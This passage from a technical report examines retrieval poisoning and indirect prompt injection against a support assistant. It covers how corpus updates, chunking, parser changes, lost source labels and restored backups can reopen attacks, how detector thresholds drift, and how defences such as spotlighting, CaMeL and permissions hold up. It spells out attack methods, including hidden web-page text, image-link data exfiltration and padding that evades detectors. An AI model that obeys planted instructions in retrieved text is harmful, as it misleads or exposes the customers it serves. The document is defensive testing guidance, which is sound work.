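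The choice of corpus mattered as much. In a pilot with nine attacks on each corpus, both planted documents reached the top ten results in four attacks on Security Stack Exchange and in all nine on FEVER, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Thornton then ran 25 attacks on a 2,000-document sample of FEVER, and the retriever returned both documents every time, with either vector or hybrid search. The paper reports this as 0% attack success because the planted documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless questions, which failed the stealth requirement. Thornton's explanation is that security vocabulary stands out in a general encyclopedia, so any question with a related word retrieves the planted text.

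Calling that a failed attack makes sense if someone is watching for documents that appear too often. Otherwise, text that reaches nearly every user is worse than text that reaches a few. The comparison also shows that hybrid search blocked all 50 attacks on one corpus and none of the 25 on another, though the difference in size may account for some of the gap.

The last case used 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Attack documents written for other corpora were never retrieved in three scenarios, while those adapted to the vendor's system ranked first or second in all three. Stored attacks often stop working like this after a migration, and it's then unclear whether the system is safer or the attack is out of date. The failed documents were also tested on a different embedding model from the one they were optimised for, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure was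 due to the corpus.

There are other reasons for caution. Thornton worked alone, used small samples, and reports two different stealth rates, 62% and 48%, for what appear to be the same 50 attacks under vector search. Counting only cases where both documents are retrieved may understate the exposure, because the trigger document contains the harmful text by itself, and at least one of the pair reached the top five in 72% of the attacks. Much of that text is bad advice for the reader, such as how to switch off a login check, so the attacks are closer to planting false information than to giving the model commands. Thornton also compared separate corpora rather than following one over time, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that a corpus whose contents change enough will behave like a different corpus.

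Hybrid search also makes the effect of an update harder to predict, because deleting a chunk can change the order of the remaining chunks. When a retriever uses embeddings alone, a deletion can only move them up. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the keyword scores for a question range from 0 to 20. A hostile chunk has a rescaled embedding score of 0.50 and a keyword score of 8, which rescales to 0.40, so its total is 0.45. A page from the manual has a rescaled embedding score of 0.85 and a keyword score of 2, which rescales to 0.10, so its total is 0.475 and it ranks higher. The company then deletes the chunk with the best keyword score, and the new best is 10. The hostile chunk's keyword score now rescales to 0.80 and its total rises to 0.65, which puts it ahead of the manual page at 0.525.

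BM25 scores also depend on the rest of the corpus, because a word's weight falls as more documents use it. Adding a thousand tickets can change the keyword scores of chunks that nobody has edited. Sung and colleagues held these weights fixed to isolate the effect of the planted documents, so their figures don't include the effect of shifts in word weights.

### Changes in how software processes documents

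Some attacks fail because a processing step happens to break them, and operators may not know that they depend on that step for protection. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that published attacks look stronger than they are because researchers tested them on short documents that did not need splitting.

The researchers trained a small language model to write planted text that still works after being split. During training, the software cut each text at a random point and rewarded the model based on whichever piece worked better. The finished texts were at most 40 tokens long, and the target system used 128-token chunks and retrieved three. On questions about Harry Potter, the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier method. Without the training that prepared the text for the pipeline, success fell to about 60%,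 although the retriever still returned the text 91% of the time. Much of the damage that processing does to the attack therefore seems to occur after retrieval, when the model reads a fragment that no longer works.

In a test log, a payload cut in half by the splitter can look the same as a payload that the model resisted. Suppose the support assistant passes a seeded-attack test because the splitter cut the payload, and the company later doubles the chunk size to give the model more context. The payload now reaches the model whole, so the earlier test result no longer applies, even though the safeguard and the model haven't changed.

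Chunk size doesn't always have that effect. Hu and colleagues found that some older attacks worked better with larger chunks, while their own attack became slightly weaker because the short planted text made up less of each chunk. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that overlap also matters, because when neighbouring chunks share text, the store may contain the planted passage more than once. In the support assistant, two copies could take two of the five places in the prompt.

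Splitting text may hinder planted instructions more than false statements, because half of a false statement can still mislead a model, while half of a command may no longer work as an instruction. The *Confundo* experiments don't settle this, since they all concern wrong facts, slanted opinions or made-up answers.

Parsing can matter even more than splitting, because it decides whether text enters the corpus at all. Hu and colleagues built a web page for a fictitious academic and added text that browsers don't display but that a scraper collects if it reads the page's source code. Of 40 questions that a RAG system could answer correctly from the unaltered page, it could answer only two from the altered one. A parser that keeps only visible text should have discarded the planted passages. If the company replaces such a parser with one that reads the source code, hidden text on the partner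 pages will enter the corpus at the next crawl, even if those pages haven't changed for a year.

Source labels are easy to lose in the same kind of change. Suppose the support assistant has a rule that it can't open a refund request while the prompt contains text from a ticket. The company then moves to a new index, and the migration script copies the text and the embeddings but leaves the source field empty. If the software treats an empty field as "manual", every ticket now counts as staff-written and the rule never applies. An attack that failed last week now succeeds, although the payload's wording and rank haven't changed.

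A seeded-attack test would reveal this only if the marker instruction enters through the ticket form and gets its label the normal way. If the tester inserts the marker directly into the index with a correct label, the rule will work and the test will pass. Safeguards that learn what ordinary documents look like can fail more gradually, as new material changes what counts as ordinary.

### Deleted text that comes back

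Deleting a hostile document at its source does not delete the copies already made of it. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination"), a tutorial on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, gives a small demonstration. The corpus held a refund policy that allowed customers 30 days. An unreviewed edit changed this to 180 days, and a rebuild copied the edit into the corpus. Eric then withdrew the edit at the source, restoring the 30-day version there, and asked the assistant about refunds five times. All five runs still retrieved the 180-day version, but none did after another rebuild.

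The experiment had 20 runs, five in each of four states. The retriever counted shared words and returned one result, with no embeddings or randomness. The five runs in each state could therefore differ only in how the model worded its answer, so they count as one observation of the retriever. The planted text was a false statement, not an instruction, but the failure would be the same for an instruction because the model reads whatever the stale corpus contains.

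The delay also helps the attacker before the first rebuild. After the unreviewed edit, the source was already wrong but the corpus was still clean. A content scan of the index would have passed then, and the next rebuild would have brought in the bad version.

Restoring a backup can bring back deleted text much later. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, point out that a chunk hidden from search may still occupy space in the index, and that snapshots and exports may preserve it after the live system has deleted it. If an upgrade goes wrong and the company restores last month's snapshot, the hostile ticket returns too, unless the restore process checks a record of withdrawn documents. A rebuild can also bring back removed text if it reads partner pages from a cache instead of fetching them again.

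Re-indexing for a new embedding model also rebuilds the index, so it may change every similarity score and restore deleted text at once. If an old attack then succeeds, the company will have to determine which of the two changes caused it. Restored text is the more likely cause when the payload matches, word for word, one recorded in a closed incident.

### How often updates cause regressions

No published study seems to follow the security of one RAG system through successive updates. Xu and colleagues note a related gap in research on poisoning defences, which reports how well the defences detect hostile text in knowledge bases that are static or built in a single batch. Each mechanism above follows from how retrieval works or has at least a small experiment behind it, but nobody has measured how often an ordinary month of updates reopens a vulnerability.

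The nearest work concerns ordinary answers rather than injection attacks. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) divided a fixed collection of web pages into seven parts and compared a system that could search one part with the same system searching all seven. The model, the prompt and the number of retrieved documents stayed the same. They asked each of 400 questions twice with each corpus. Answers from different corpora disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for answers from the same corpus, so the change of corpus accounts for about 10 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because many of the changes cancelled out. For 40 questions, the system gave one answer both times before the expansion and another both times after it.

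The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. On a second set of 200, only five answers flipped in this consistent way. The support assistant's corpus also grows far less than sevenfold in a month, so these percentages don't estimate its monthly risk. The finding that a stable average can hide many individual changes still applies. A company that tracks only its assistant's overall accuracy could miss an update that changed the text the model receives on one subject.

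In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) simulated updates by altering documents, retrieved passages and retrieval settings in 11 ways, including edits to facts and changes to chunking. They then checked whether the answers changed or stayed the same as expected. Across more than 28,000 altered versions from five datasets, the systems failed this check in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. Changes made before indexing and changes made directly to the retrieved passages exposed largely different faults, with an overlap of 12% to 45%. A tester who edited only the retrieved passages would therefore have missed many of the faults that appeared when the documents changed.

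These were also tests of correctness, with no attacker, and Kim and colleagues chose the alterations to provoke faults. Nobody can convert a rate of 5% or 10% into the chance that next week's tickets, or the next manual, will let a planted instruction through. Some updates will close a vulnerability instead of opening one, and the published work doesn't show the proportion of each. The company can get a figure for its own assistant only by running the same attacks before and after its updates and counting how many results change.

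## Which defences depend on the corpus and which do not

A corpus update can weaken some defences even when nobody changes their settings, so the company has to re-test those defences after updates. Others work the same way whatever the documents contain. The table sorts common defences by what they rely on.

| Dependence on the corpus | Defence | What it relies on | What a corpus change can do |
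|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Detectors with a fixed threshold | New documents scoring like old ones | Increase false alarms, misses or both |
| Strong | Filters for unusual wording or similarity | A fixed measure of what is usual | Make ordinary text look unusual, or hostile text look ordinary |
| Strong | Lists of approved sources | The same people writing for each source | Bring in new authors under an approved name |
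| Partial | Marking retrieved text as data | The model respecting the marks | Bring in payloads that read like ordinary documents |
| Partial | Training models to ignore instructions in data | Attacks resembling those in the training | Bring in kinds of text that the training didn't cover |
| Slight | Tool permissions, blocked links, human approval, separating reading from acting | Code or people outside the model | Little, provided that source labels survive |

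Hybrid search belongs with the strongly dependent defences, since it blocked every attack on one corpus and none on another.

### Detectors with a fixed threshold

A detector is usually a small model that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. Software blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, an engineer typically runs the detector on a sample of ordinary documents and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. The software will then wrongly block about 1% of ordinary documents like those in the sample.

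Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and follow a bell curve for each kind of text. Ordinary support tickets average 20, with a standard deviation of 10. Tickets with planted instructions average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. The company sets the threshold at 43. It then starts indexing partners' setup guides, which consist largely of commands, so ordinary guides average 35. Guides with planted instructions average only 50, because each instruction is surrounded by more harmless text. The standard deviations stay the same.

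| Documents | Threshold | Ordinary documents flagged | Planted instructions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 43 | 1% | 13% |
| Setup guides | 43 | 21% | 32% |
| Setup guides | 58 | 1% | 70% |

At the old threshold, the detector raises more false alarms and misses more planted instructions. If the guides add 2,000 chunks, it flags about 420 harmless ones instead of the 20 the company expected. Raising the threshold to 58 for the guides brings false alarms back to 1%, but the detector then misses 70% of the planted instructions. No threshold makes the detector as accurate on the guides as it was on the tickets, because the scores of harmless chunks and planted instructions overlap more in the guides.

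Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured this kind of failure on three published detectors and on a general-purpose model (Qwen2.5-7B) asked to judge whether a text contained an injection. For each one, Biswas took a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts and applied it unchanged to emails and tables. Some of these ended with an instruction, such as to translate or encode the answer.

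| Detector | Ordinary text flagged: prompts → documents | Attacks missed: prompts → documents |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% → 39.7% | 54.8% → 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1.0% → 14.5% | 53.2% → 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 1.0% → 2.7% | 83.7% → 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 1.0% → 0.1% | 31.2% → 80.5% |

The attacks changed along with the documents, so the move to documents doesn't account for all of the increase in misses. Even so, in the last row the judge's false alarms fell almost to zero while its misses more than doubled, so a company that monitored only false alarms might think the judge had improved.

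A lower threshold would recover many of the attacks the judge missed, because it still scored a random attack above a random ordinary document about 91% of the time. For ProtectAI-v2 the figure was 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, and moving the threshold can't fix that. The company needs fresh examples of attacks in the new type of document, as well as fresh ordinary documents, to find out which problem it has.

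Surrounding text can hide an attack from a detector. When Biswas placed benign-worded instructions in 600 characters of meaningless padding, ProtectAI-v2 gave them an average score of 0.60 out of 1. The average was 0.007 when the surrounding text was coherent, harmless and the same length.

A detector's error rates also depend on the subject of the document. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged no ordinary medical texts but 25% of legal ones at the same threshold. A second detector found at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary, but only 44% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. The detectors Shire and Kim trained also flagged many harmless prompts about security or instructions, and no threshold combined good overall accuracy with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on these prompts. A new chapter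 on account security in the manual could cause similar false alarms.

When a detector raises false alarms, the assistant loses useful documents. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a detector cut attack success against the open model Qwen3-32B from 29.8% to 6.3%. With no attack present, it also cut the share of tasks the model completed from 83.5% to 37.1%.

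### Filters for unusual text, and approved sources

Some filters check for signs of tampering instead of instructions. A perplexity filter measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, which helps against the odd word sequences that automated searches produce. Its threshold also comes from particular documents. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) used a perplexity limit of 200 because one type of attack had always exceeded 1,000 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. A support ticket with a pasted error log may also be hard to predict, so a limit that suits web passages could reject it.

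A similarity filter removes text that matches the question unusually well, because an attacker has to make planted text rank highly. If the manual's writers added a page whose headings repeat customers' questions word for word, the filter might discard the best page in the corpus for answering them. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) combines the two filters in a defence called RAGuard.

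Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, compared ten defences on four corpora. The threshold for one filter, DRS, was set to flag 1% of clean documents, but it flagged 10.3%. A perplexity filter with the same target flagged only 0.3%, so thresholds can err in either direction. The perplexity filter missed all of the original PoisonedRAG passages, which target general-knowledge questions, but only 6% of the passages that Kumar and Sahaym built from the same template for a medical corpus. They attribute the difference to the corpora and to how each set of passages was generated.

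The same study suggests that published results for these filters are too favourable. The original PoisonedRAG software puts the target question at the start of each planted passage, which makes the passage easy to spot. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages, and RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. Of 21 published evaluations of RAG defences, 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Without that rate, a company can't tell how often a filter would flag harmless text, before or after an update.

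The same attack can also be much harder to detect in one corpus than in another. Thornton found that the difficulty of detection varied by a factor of 13 to 62 between Security Stack Exchange and Wikipedia articles. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are normal on a security forum, so they do little to help a filter identify an attack there.

A list of approved sources has no threshold, but it still depends on the corpus. Approving a partner's website assumes that the partner writes its content. If the partner adds a comment section, or lets its domain name lapse and a stranger registers it, strangers can write to the corpus even though the list hasn't changed. The list also offers little protection against payloads in support tickets, or against an employee who plants one in the manual.

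### Marking retrieved text and training the model

Spotlighting marks retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. *RAISED* (2026) describes a common version, in which software puts a pair of symbols around each retrieved text and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Other versions encode the text. The software marks every chunk, old or new, so updating the corpus doesn't disable the defence.

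Spotlighting had a small effect in recent measurements. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Spotlighting reduced their success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1%, but not with Kimi K2.5 (17.4% without it, 17.5% with it). *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* tested three open models, on which attacks succeeded 22% to 30% of the time without either defence. Spotlighting lowered these rates by 3 to 9 percentage points, while repeating the user's request after the retrieved text roughly halved them.

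Spotlighting's marks show the model where a text came from, but the model still has to act on that information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) treats spotlighting as any reversible change to the text and proves that some possible model would react to the marked text exactly as it would to the original. Whether spotlighting is secure therefore depends on an assumption about the model that the proof can't establish. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting also doesn't help the model when a payload resembles the rest of the document. That resemblance depends on the corpus, since an instruction to open a refund request stands out in a product description but much less in a set of procedures for refund staff.

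Developers can also train a model to resist injection by giving it examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) combines this with marking, by training the model to read a labelled data block without following instructions inside it. The resistance is then in the model's parameters, which no document can change. The low attack success rates in recent system cards come largely from models trained to resist injection. But training covers only some kinds of attack, and a corpus update can introduce one it didn't cover. A new model version needs a full re-test, while an ordinary batch of tickets gives much less reason for one unless it contains a new kind of document.

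A company may well combine these methods, in which case the most corpus-dependent one determines how often it has to re-test. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested a combination in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They labelled each text by source, scanned users' messages and retrieved chunks, and checked the responses. Attack success fell from 71.4% to 11.3% on GPT-4o and two small open models. The framework includes monthly retraining only for the classifier that screens users' messages, while the scanner for retrieved chunks uses a fixed list of patterns. The 4.8% false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how many harmless documents the scanner would remove after an update.

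### Limits outside the model

Permissions are the simplest limit that doesn't depend on what the model reads. If the refund system accepts requests only for the account of the customer who is logged in, no planted ticket can make the assistant refund someone else's order. The refund system has to enforce this itself, because a payload could cause the model to ignore a rule in the system prompt.

A company can also use a tool filter to restrict tools for each question. The model chooses the tools it needs based on the user's request, before it reads any untrusted text, and the filter withholds the rest. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, a tool filter cut attack success to between 6% and 8%. In runs without attacks, task completion rose by 3 points for one model and fell by 5 and 11 points for the other two. *ActGuard* (2026) reported a much larger drop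 on another benchmark, AgentDyn, where the utility score fell from 35.4 to 5.4.

Permissions only help if the permitted actions are safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that is allowed to send email, where an injected instruction can put private data into a plausible message. An attacker can also get the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's details. The customer's browser then sends those details to the server when it loads the image. Before the customer sees the answer, software can remove every link and image that doesn't point to a site on a short approved list.

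*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter was searching for known secrets that the testers had embedded, which is much easier than recognising a false telephone number.

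Human approval works if the employee checks a refund request against the account record. If the employee reads only the assistant's summary of why the customer deserves a refund, the approval depends on the corpus, because a planted ticket may have shaped that summary.

### Separating reading from acting

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that writes a short program from the user's request alone. If a customer asked for a refund on an order, provided it still qualifies, the program would look up the order, search the corpus for the refund period, and open a request if the order is recent enough. A second, quarantined model reads the retrieved chunks and returns the number of days. It can't use tools or change the program.

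If a planted ticket contains an instruction to email the customer's details to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no such step. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from and checks this against a policy before every tool call. The company could use that policy to require that the refund amount come from the account record, not a ticket. But a planted falsehood can still change the refund period from 30 days to 180, and the program will then open a request that it shouldn't.

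CaMeL's reported drawbacks vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark, with comparable task performance. *ActGuard*, which proposes a competing defence, reports that on AgentDyn CaMeL reduced attack success from 51% to zero, but its utility score was also zero and each task took about four times as long. The drop in attack success is weak evidence of security, because an assistant that does nothing useful is hard to misuse. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to models that operate a computer and reports that it increased the amount of text they generated about 35-fold.

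*INFUSE* (2026) found that neither a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principle nor Progent, another privilege control, clearly reduced attacks. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, which controlled shell commands. One shell command can do many things, so it may be harder to restrict than a refund tool.

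CaMeL can also fail when one agent passes text to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a case in which one agent reads an injection from a database and forwards it to a second agent, whose planning model receives it as a request. CaMeL also needs correct source labels, which a migration can erase.

### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Most of the figures so far come from fixed sets of attacks. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees how the defence responds and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Under adaptive attack, the rates were above 90% for most of the 12.

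Every method here that relies on a model's judgement failed. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four detectors missed more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth missed 71%, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

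Unlike a customer filing tickets, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated search received the detector's score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a support desk receives. But their results weaken the evidence from a routine re-test. If the company reruns the same stored attacks after each update, a pass shows only that those attacks still fail, and an attacker who can adapt may do much better.

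None of the 12 defences worked by limiting what a system may do, so the study doesn't count against permissions or approval.

### Whether limiting harm makes re-testing unnecessary

If the company can't stop the model from obeying a planted instruction, it could limit the damage and stop worrying about each update. Let $h$ be the last factor in the product formula, the chance that an obeyed instruction causes harm. The other three factors can't exceed 1, so $P(H) \le h$. An update can change those three, but it can't raise the chance of harm from one question above $h$. Suppose refunds are limited to $50 and an employee rejects 98% of the false requests. In a very bad month, a planted ticket reaches the model on 1,000 questions and the model obeys every time. The company pays 20 false refunds, at most $1,000 in total. It might reasonably accept that risk instead of paying for a test after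 every batch of tickets.

The argument works for refunds but not for answers, because the assistant has to show customers text based on the corpus. It can give a customer a false billing number without calling a tool or getting approval, so a limit on refunds wouldn't prevent this. Thornton gave five models 15 scenarios each, with planted documents already in the prompt. The answer contained usable harmful instructions in 7 of the 15 cases for GPT-5.3, the most resistant model, and 14 of 15 for Llama 4. The questions were often about something risky, such as how to bypass a login, so the rate for ordinary support questions may differ.

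The value of $h$ can also change, for instance if the company raises the refund limit, lets small refunds through without review, or adds an email tool. This is a good reason to re-test when permissions change, but not after every corpus update.

How often the company needs to test after updates therefore depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer can do. For a support assistant that gives out billing numbers, the harm may be considerable, and limiting its tools will not remove the need for regular tests. The limits are easy to check, because a tester can send a forbidden request straight to the refund system with the assistant's credentials and see whether the system refuses it, without involving the model or the corpus.

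## Deciding which changes require a re-test

The support assistant takes in a new ticket every 90 seconds on average, so the company can't run every test after every change. It needs a rule that calls for quick checks after routine changes and more demanding tests after changes that could undo an earlier result. One workable rule has four steps: record the change, classify it, estimate how many answers it could affect, and choose the test.

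### Recording and classifying a change

The record should list the chunks that an update added, removed or altered, with their sources. It should also list the assistant's current settings: the parser, chunk size, embedding model, search settings, language model, system prompt and tool permissions. Staff will forget to report some changes, and others happen outside the company, such as when a partner adds a comment section to its pages. Software should therefore build the record by comparing the new state with the old one. For the corpus, it can compute a hash of every chunk (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) and list the hashes that appeared or disappeared. In its 2024 generative AI profile, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly advises organisations to track deletions and corrections in their datasets so that they can still verify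 where content came from.

The company classifies a change by which of the four steps of an attack it could make easier: getting malicious text into the corpus, getting it retrieved, getting the model to follow its instructions, or causing harm. A release that combines several changes needs all the tests that each change would need alone. Where possible, the company should release changes separately so that a failed test has one likely cause.

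The available tests include the content scan and the seeded-attack test. The company also keeps a regression set of attacks that once succeeded and reruns it after relevant changes. A permission check sends forbidden requests directly to the refund system. In the table, a "full" seeded-attack test covers every source and every kind of attack the testers have.

| Change | Step it can make easier | Test |
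|---|---|---|
| Routine edit by a trusted author | Admission, retrieval | Scan the edited chunks |
| New customer text | Admission, retrieval | Scan every ticket; run the regression set when the tickets reach a cumulative trigger |
| New source | Admission, retrieval | Scan the whole source; run a seeded-attack test with markers that enter through it |
| Bulk import | Admission, retrieval | Scan the import; run the regression set |
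| Mass deletion | Retrieval | Scan the chunks that newly reach the top five; run the regression set |
| New parsing or chunking | Admission, retrieval, obedience | Scan the whole corpus as newly processed; run a full seeded-attack test that starts from raw documents |
| New embedding model | Retrieval | Scan the chunks that newly reach the top five; run a full seeded-attack test |
| Restored backup | Admission, retrieval | Compare the backup with the list of withdrawn documents; scan what it brings back; run the regression set |
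| New language model | Obedience | Run a full seeded-attack test and the regression set |
| New tool permission | Harm | Run a permission check; run a seeded-attack test with payloads that ask for the new action |

These assignments are judgements based on how each change can invalidate an earlier test result. No published experiment seems to have compared such tables.

The first row is the easiest to dispute, because an intruder can use a trusted author's account. But running a seeded-attack test after every spelling correction would use up the testers' time. The company can limit the risk by classing an edit as "routine" only if a known author changes a few sentences on an existing page and adds no link, telephone number or refund rule. The monthly release of the manual contains many edits at once, so the company should treat it as a bulk import.

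A new tool permission is easy to overlook as a reason to re-test, since the documents, retriever and model stay the same. But text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, as Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. The regression set won't reveal this by itself, because it has no payloads for actions that didn't exist when the testers wrote it.

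*The Adversarial Attack Your AI Test Plan Is Missing*, by the software consultancy Forte Group, recommends a simpler rule, which is to rerun the attack tests on every release candidate and after knowledge-base updates. That works for a corpus that changes once a month, but with 1,000 tickets a day, someone still has to decide what counts as an update.

### Measuring reach with top-K turnover

The number of documents in an update is a poor guide to how many answers it could affect. A better measure is top-K turnover, the share of retrieved chunks that change, over a fixed set of questions, between two versions of the corpus. Let $Q$ be the set of questions, $S_0(q)$ the top-K chunks for question $q$ before the update, and $S_1(q)$ the top-K chunks after it. Then

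$$T = \frac{1}{K\,|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \left| S_1(q) \setminus S_0(q) \right|.$$

The sum counts the chunks that the retriever returns for each question after the update but didn't return for it before. An edited chunk counts as new, so the software should compare the chunks' text, not their IDs. With 200 questions and K = 5, the retriever returns 1,000 chunks. If 150 of them are new after the update, turnover is 150/1,000, or 15%.

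The same 15% turnover can result from very different updates. If 150 questions each have one new chunk, the update affects three-quarters of the questions. If 30 questions have all five chunks replaced, it affects only 15% of the questions, but the model now answers those from entirely new material. The company should therefore look at turnover by subject as well as overall.

Measuring turnover takes only 200 searches on each version and no calls to the language model. Many large indexes use approximate search, which can return slightly different chunks after a rebuild even when the documents are the same. The company can measure this background turnover by rebuilding the index once without changing the documents. If that rebuild produces turnover of 1%, then 1% turnover after an update is only weak evidence that the update itself had an effect.

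The comparison also produces a list of chunks to review. Some chunks will fill several of the 150 places, so there may be only 60 or 70 different ones, few enough for a person to read. Reading them is most useful after a mass deletion, when there is no new text to scan and the danger is an old chunk that has moved up in the rankings.

### Why low turnover should never cancel a test

A small update can have high turnover. Suppose the writers add a page of common billing questions that becomes ten chunks, or 0.025% of the corpus. If each chunk reaches the top five for 15 of the 200 questions, the page takes 150 of the 1,000 places and turnover is 15%. A larger update, such as a thousand tickets about one rare printer fault, might produce no turnover.

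A single hostile chunk can do damage even when turnover is close to zero. If it takes one place for one of the 200 questions, turnover is 0.1%. If those questions mirror what customers ask and the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, the chunk would be in the prompt about 50 times each month.

Turnover can also be zero while customers receive hostile text, because the fixed set may not include the question that retrieves it. If testers draw 200 questions at random from real traffic, they have a 37% chance of missing a subject that makes up 0.5% of traffic ($0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$). Any older set will also lack subjects that customers have only just begun to ask about. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) (PCI DSS), the security rules for organisations that handle payment cards, similarly warns assessors that testing the same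 sample every year can leave variations elsewhere undetected. The company should keep adding questions, and run each new one on both versions of the corpus so that the comparison stays fair.

Turnover also can't register a new language model or a new tool permission, since neither affects which chunks the retriever returns.

For these reasons the company should use turnover only to add tests, never to cancel them. If a routine edit to the manual produces 15% turnover, the company should run the regression set as well as the scan. After a bulk import, it should still run both tests in the table even if turnover is only 0.2%. There seems to be no published threshold for adding a test, so any starting threshold, such as 10%, is a guess. The company can improve on it by recording turnover next to its test results. After a year it may be able to see whether the updates with high turnover were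 the ones that changed the outcome of stored attacks.

### Adding up small changes

If the company compares each version only with the one before it, a series of small updates can replace much of what the model reads without triggering a re-test. Suppose each day's update changes 1% of the retrieved chunks and the threshold for a re-test is 10%. If the changes fall at random and no replaced chunk returns, turnover since the last test passes 10% on day 11 and reaches 26% on day 30 ($1 - 0.99^{30}$). The real figure may be lower, because some subjects change repeatedly while others hardly change. The company should therefore measure turnover directly, by comparing today's results with those saved at the last seeded-attack test.

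Turnover should be only one of the cumulative triggers, because it shows little about a single hostile chunk. The company can also count the chunks that outsiders have added since the last test. With a limit of 5,000, the support tickets would trigger the regression set about every five days. A third counter can track minor settings changes, such as slightly longer chunks or a reworded system prompt, and trigger a test after every three.

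The company should reset each counter only after running the test it belongs to. A content scan doesn't test whether the model follows injected instructions, so it shouldn't reset the counter for the regression set. Scans also need to cover documents together, because an attacker can spread one claim over several documents, as Pereira and colleagues did. A periodic scan of all recent tickets on the same subject is more likely to find such a set than a scan of each ticket alone.

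### Calendar-based, change-triggered and continuous testing

The rule so far calls for tests only in response to changes. Tests therefore run when a result is most likely to have changed, and the cause of a failure is easier to find because few changes have occurred since the last test. But if a change isn't recorded, the test for it won't run. A corpus that never changed would also go untested for years, while attackers found better phrasings and customers asked new questions.

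Calendar-based testing, in which the company runs the same tests on fixed dates, doesn't have that problem. Staff can plan for it, an auditor can check it easily, and it picks up changes that nobody recorded. But if the company tests on the first of the month and releases the manual on the second, a vulnerability that the release reopens could go unnoticed for four weeks.

In continuous testing, software scans each document as it arrives and runs a few seeded attacks every day. For a fast-changing source such as the tickets, this gives the shortest delay, and the daily results help show when a failure began. But a handful of attacks a day can easily miss a modest rise in the attack success rate. Someone also has to review the alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tickets would produce ten false alarms a day, and reviewers may start to dismiss them.

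There is no settled view on which approach is best. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues collected experts' views for NIST at three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They list as open questions how often to re-evaluate systems, whether time or events should determine the schedule, and what should trigger a re-evaluation.

The support assistant probably needs all three because its sources change at different speeds. The company can scan tickets continuously, use the table for everything else, and set a deadline for a full test even if nothing has triggered one.

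### What standards and laws require

Companies that look for an official interval will find general duties to test and very little about documents.

| Document | Addressed to | Binding? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, PCI Security Standards Council | Organisations that handle payment card data | Yes, where card brands or the banks that process card payments require it | Penetration tests at least every 12 months and after significant change |
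| Generative AI profile, NIST | Organisations that design, develop or use generative AI | No | Adversarial testing "at a regular cadence" |
| SP 800-137, NIST's guide to continuous monitoring | US federal agencies | Not on private companies | Often enough to support decisions about risk |
| Testing and red-teaming guides, OWASP | Anyone who builds or tests AI systems | No | Continuous monitoring in addition to tests |
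| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | Robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |

None of them appears to name an interval for changes to a retrieval corpus.

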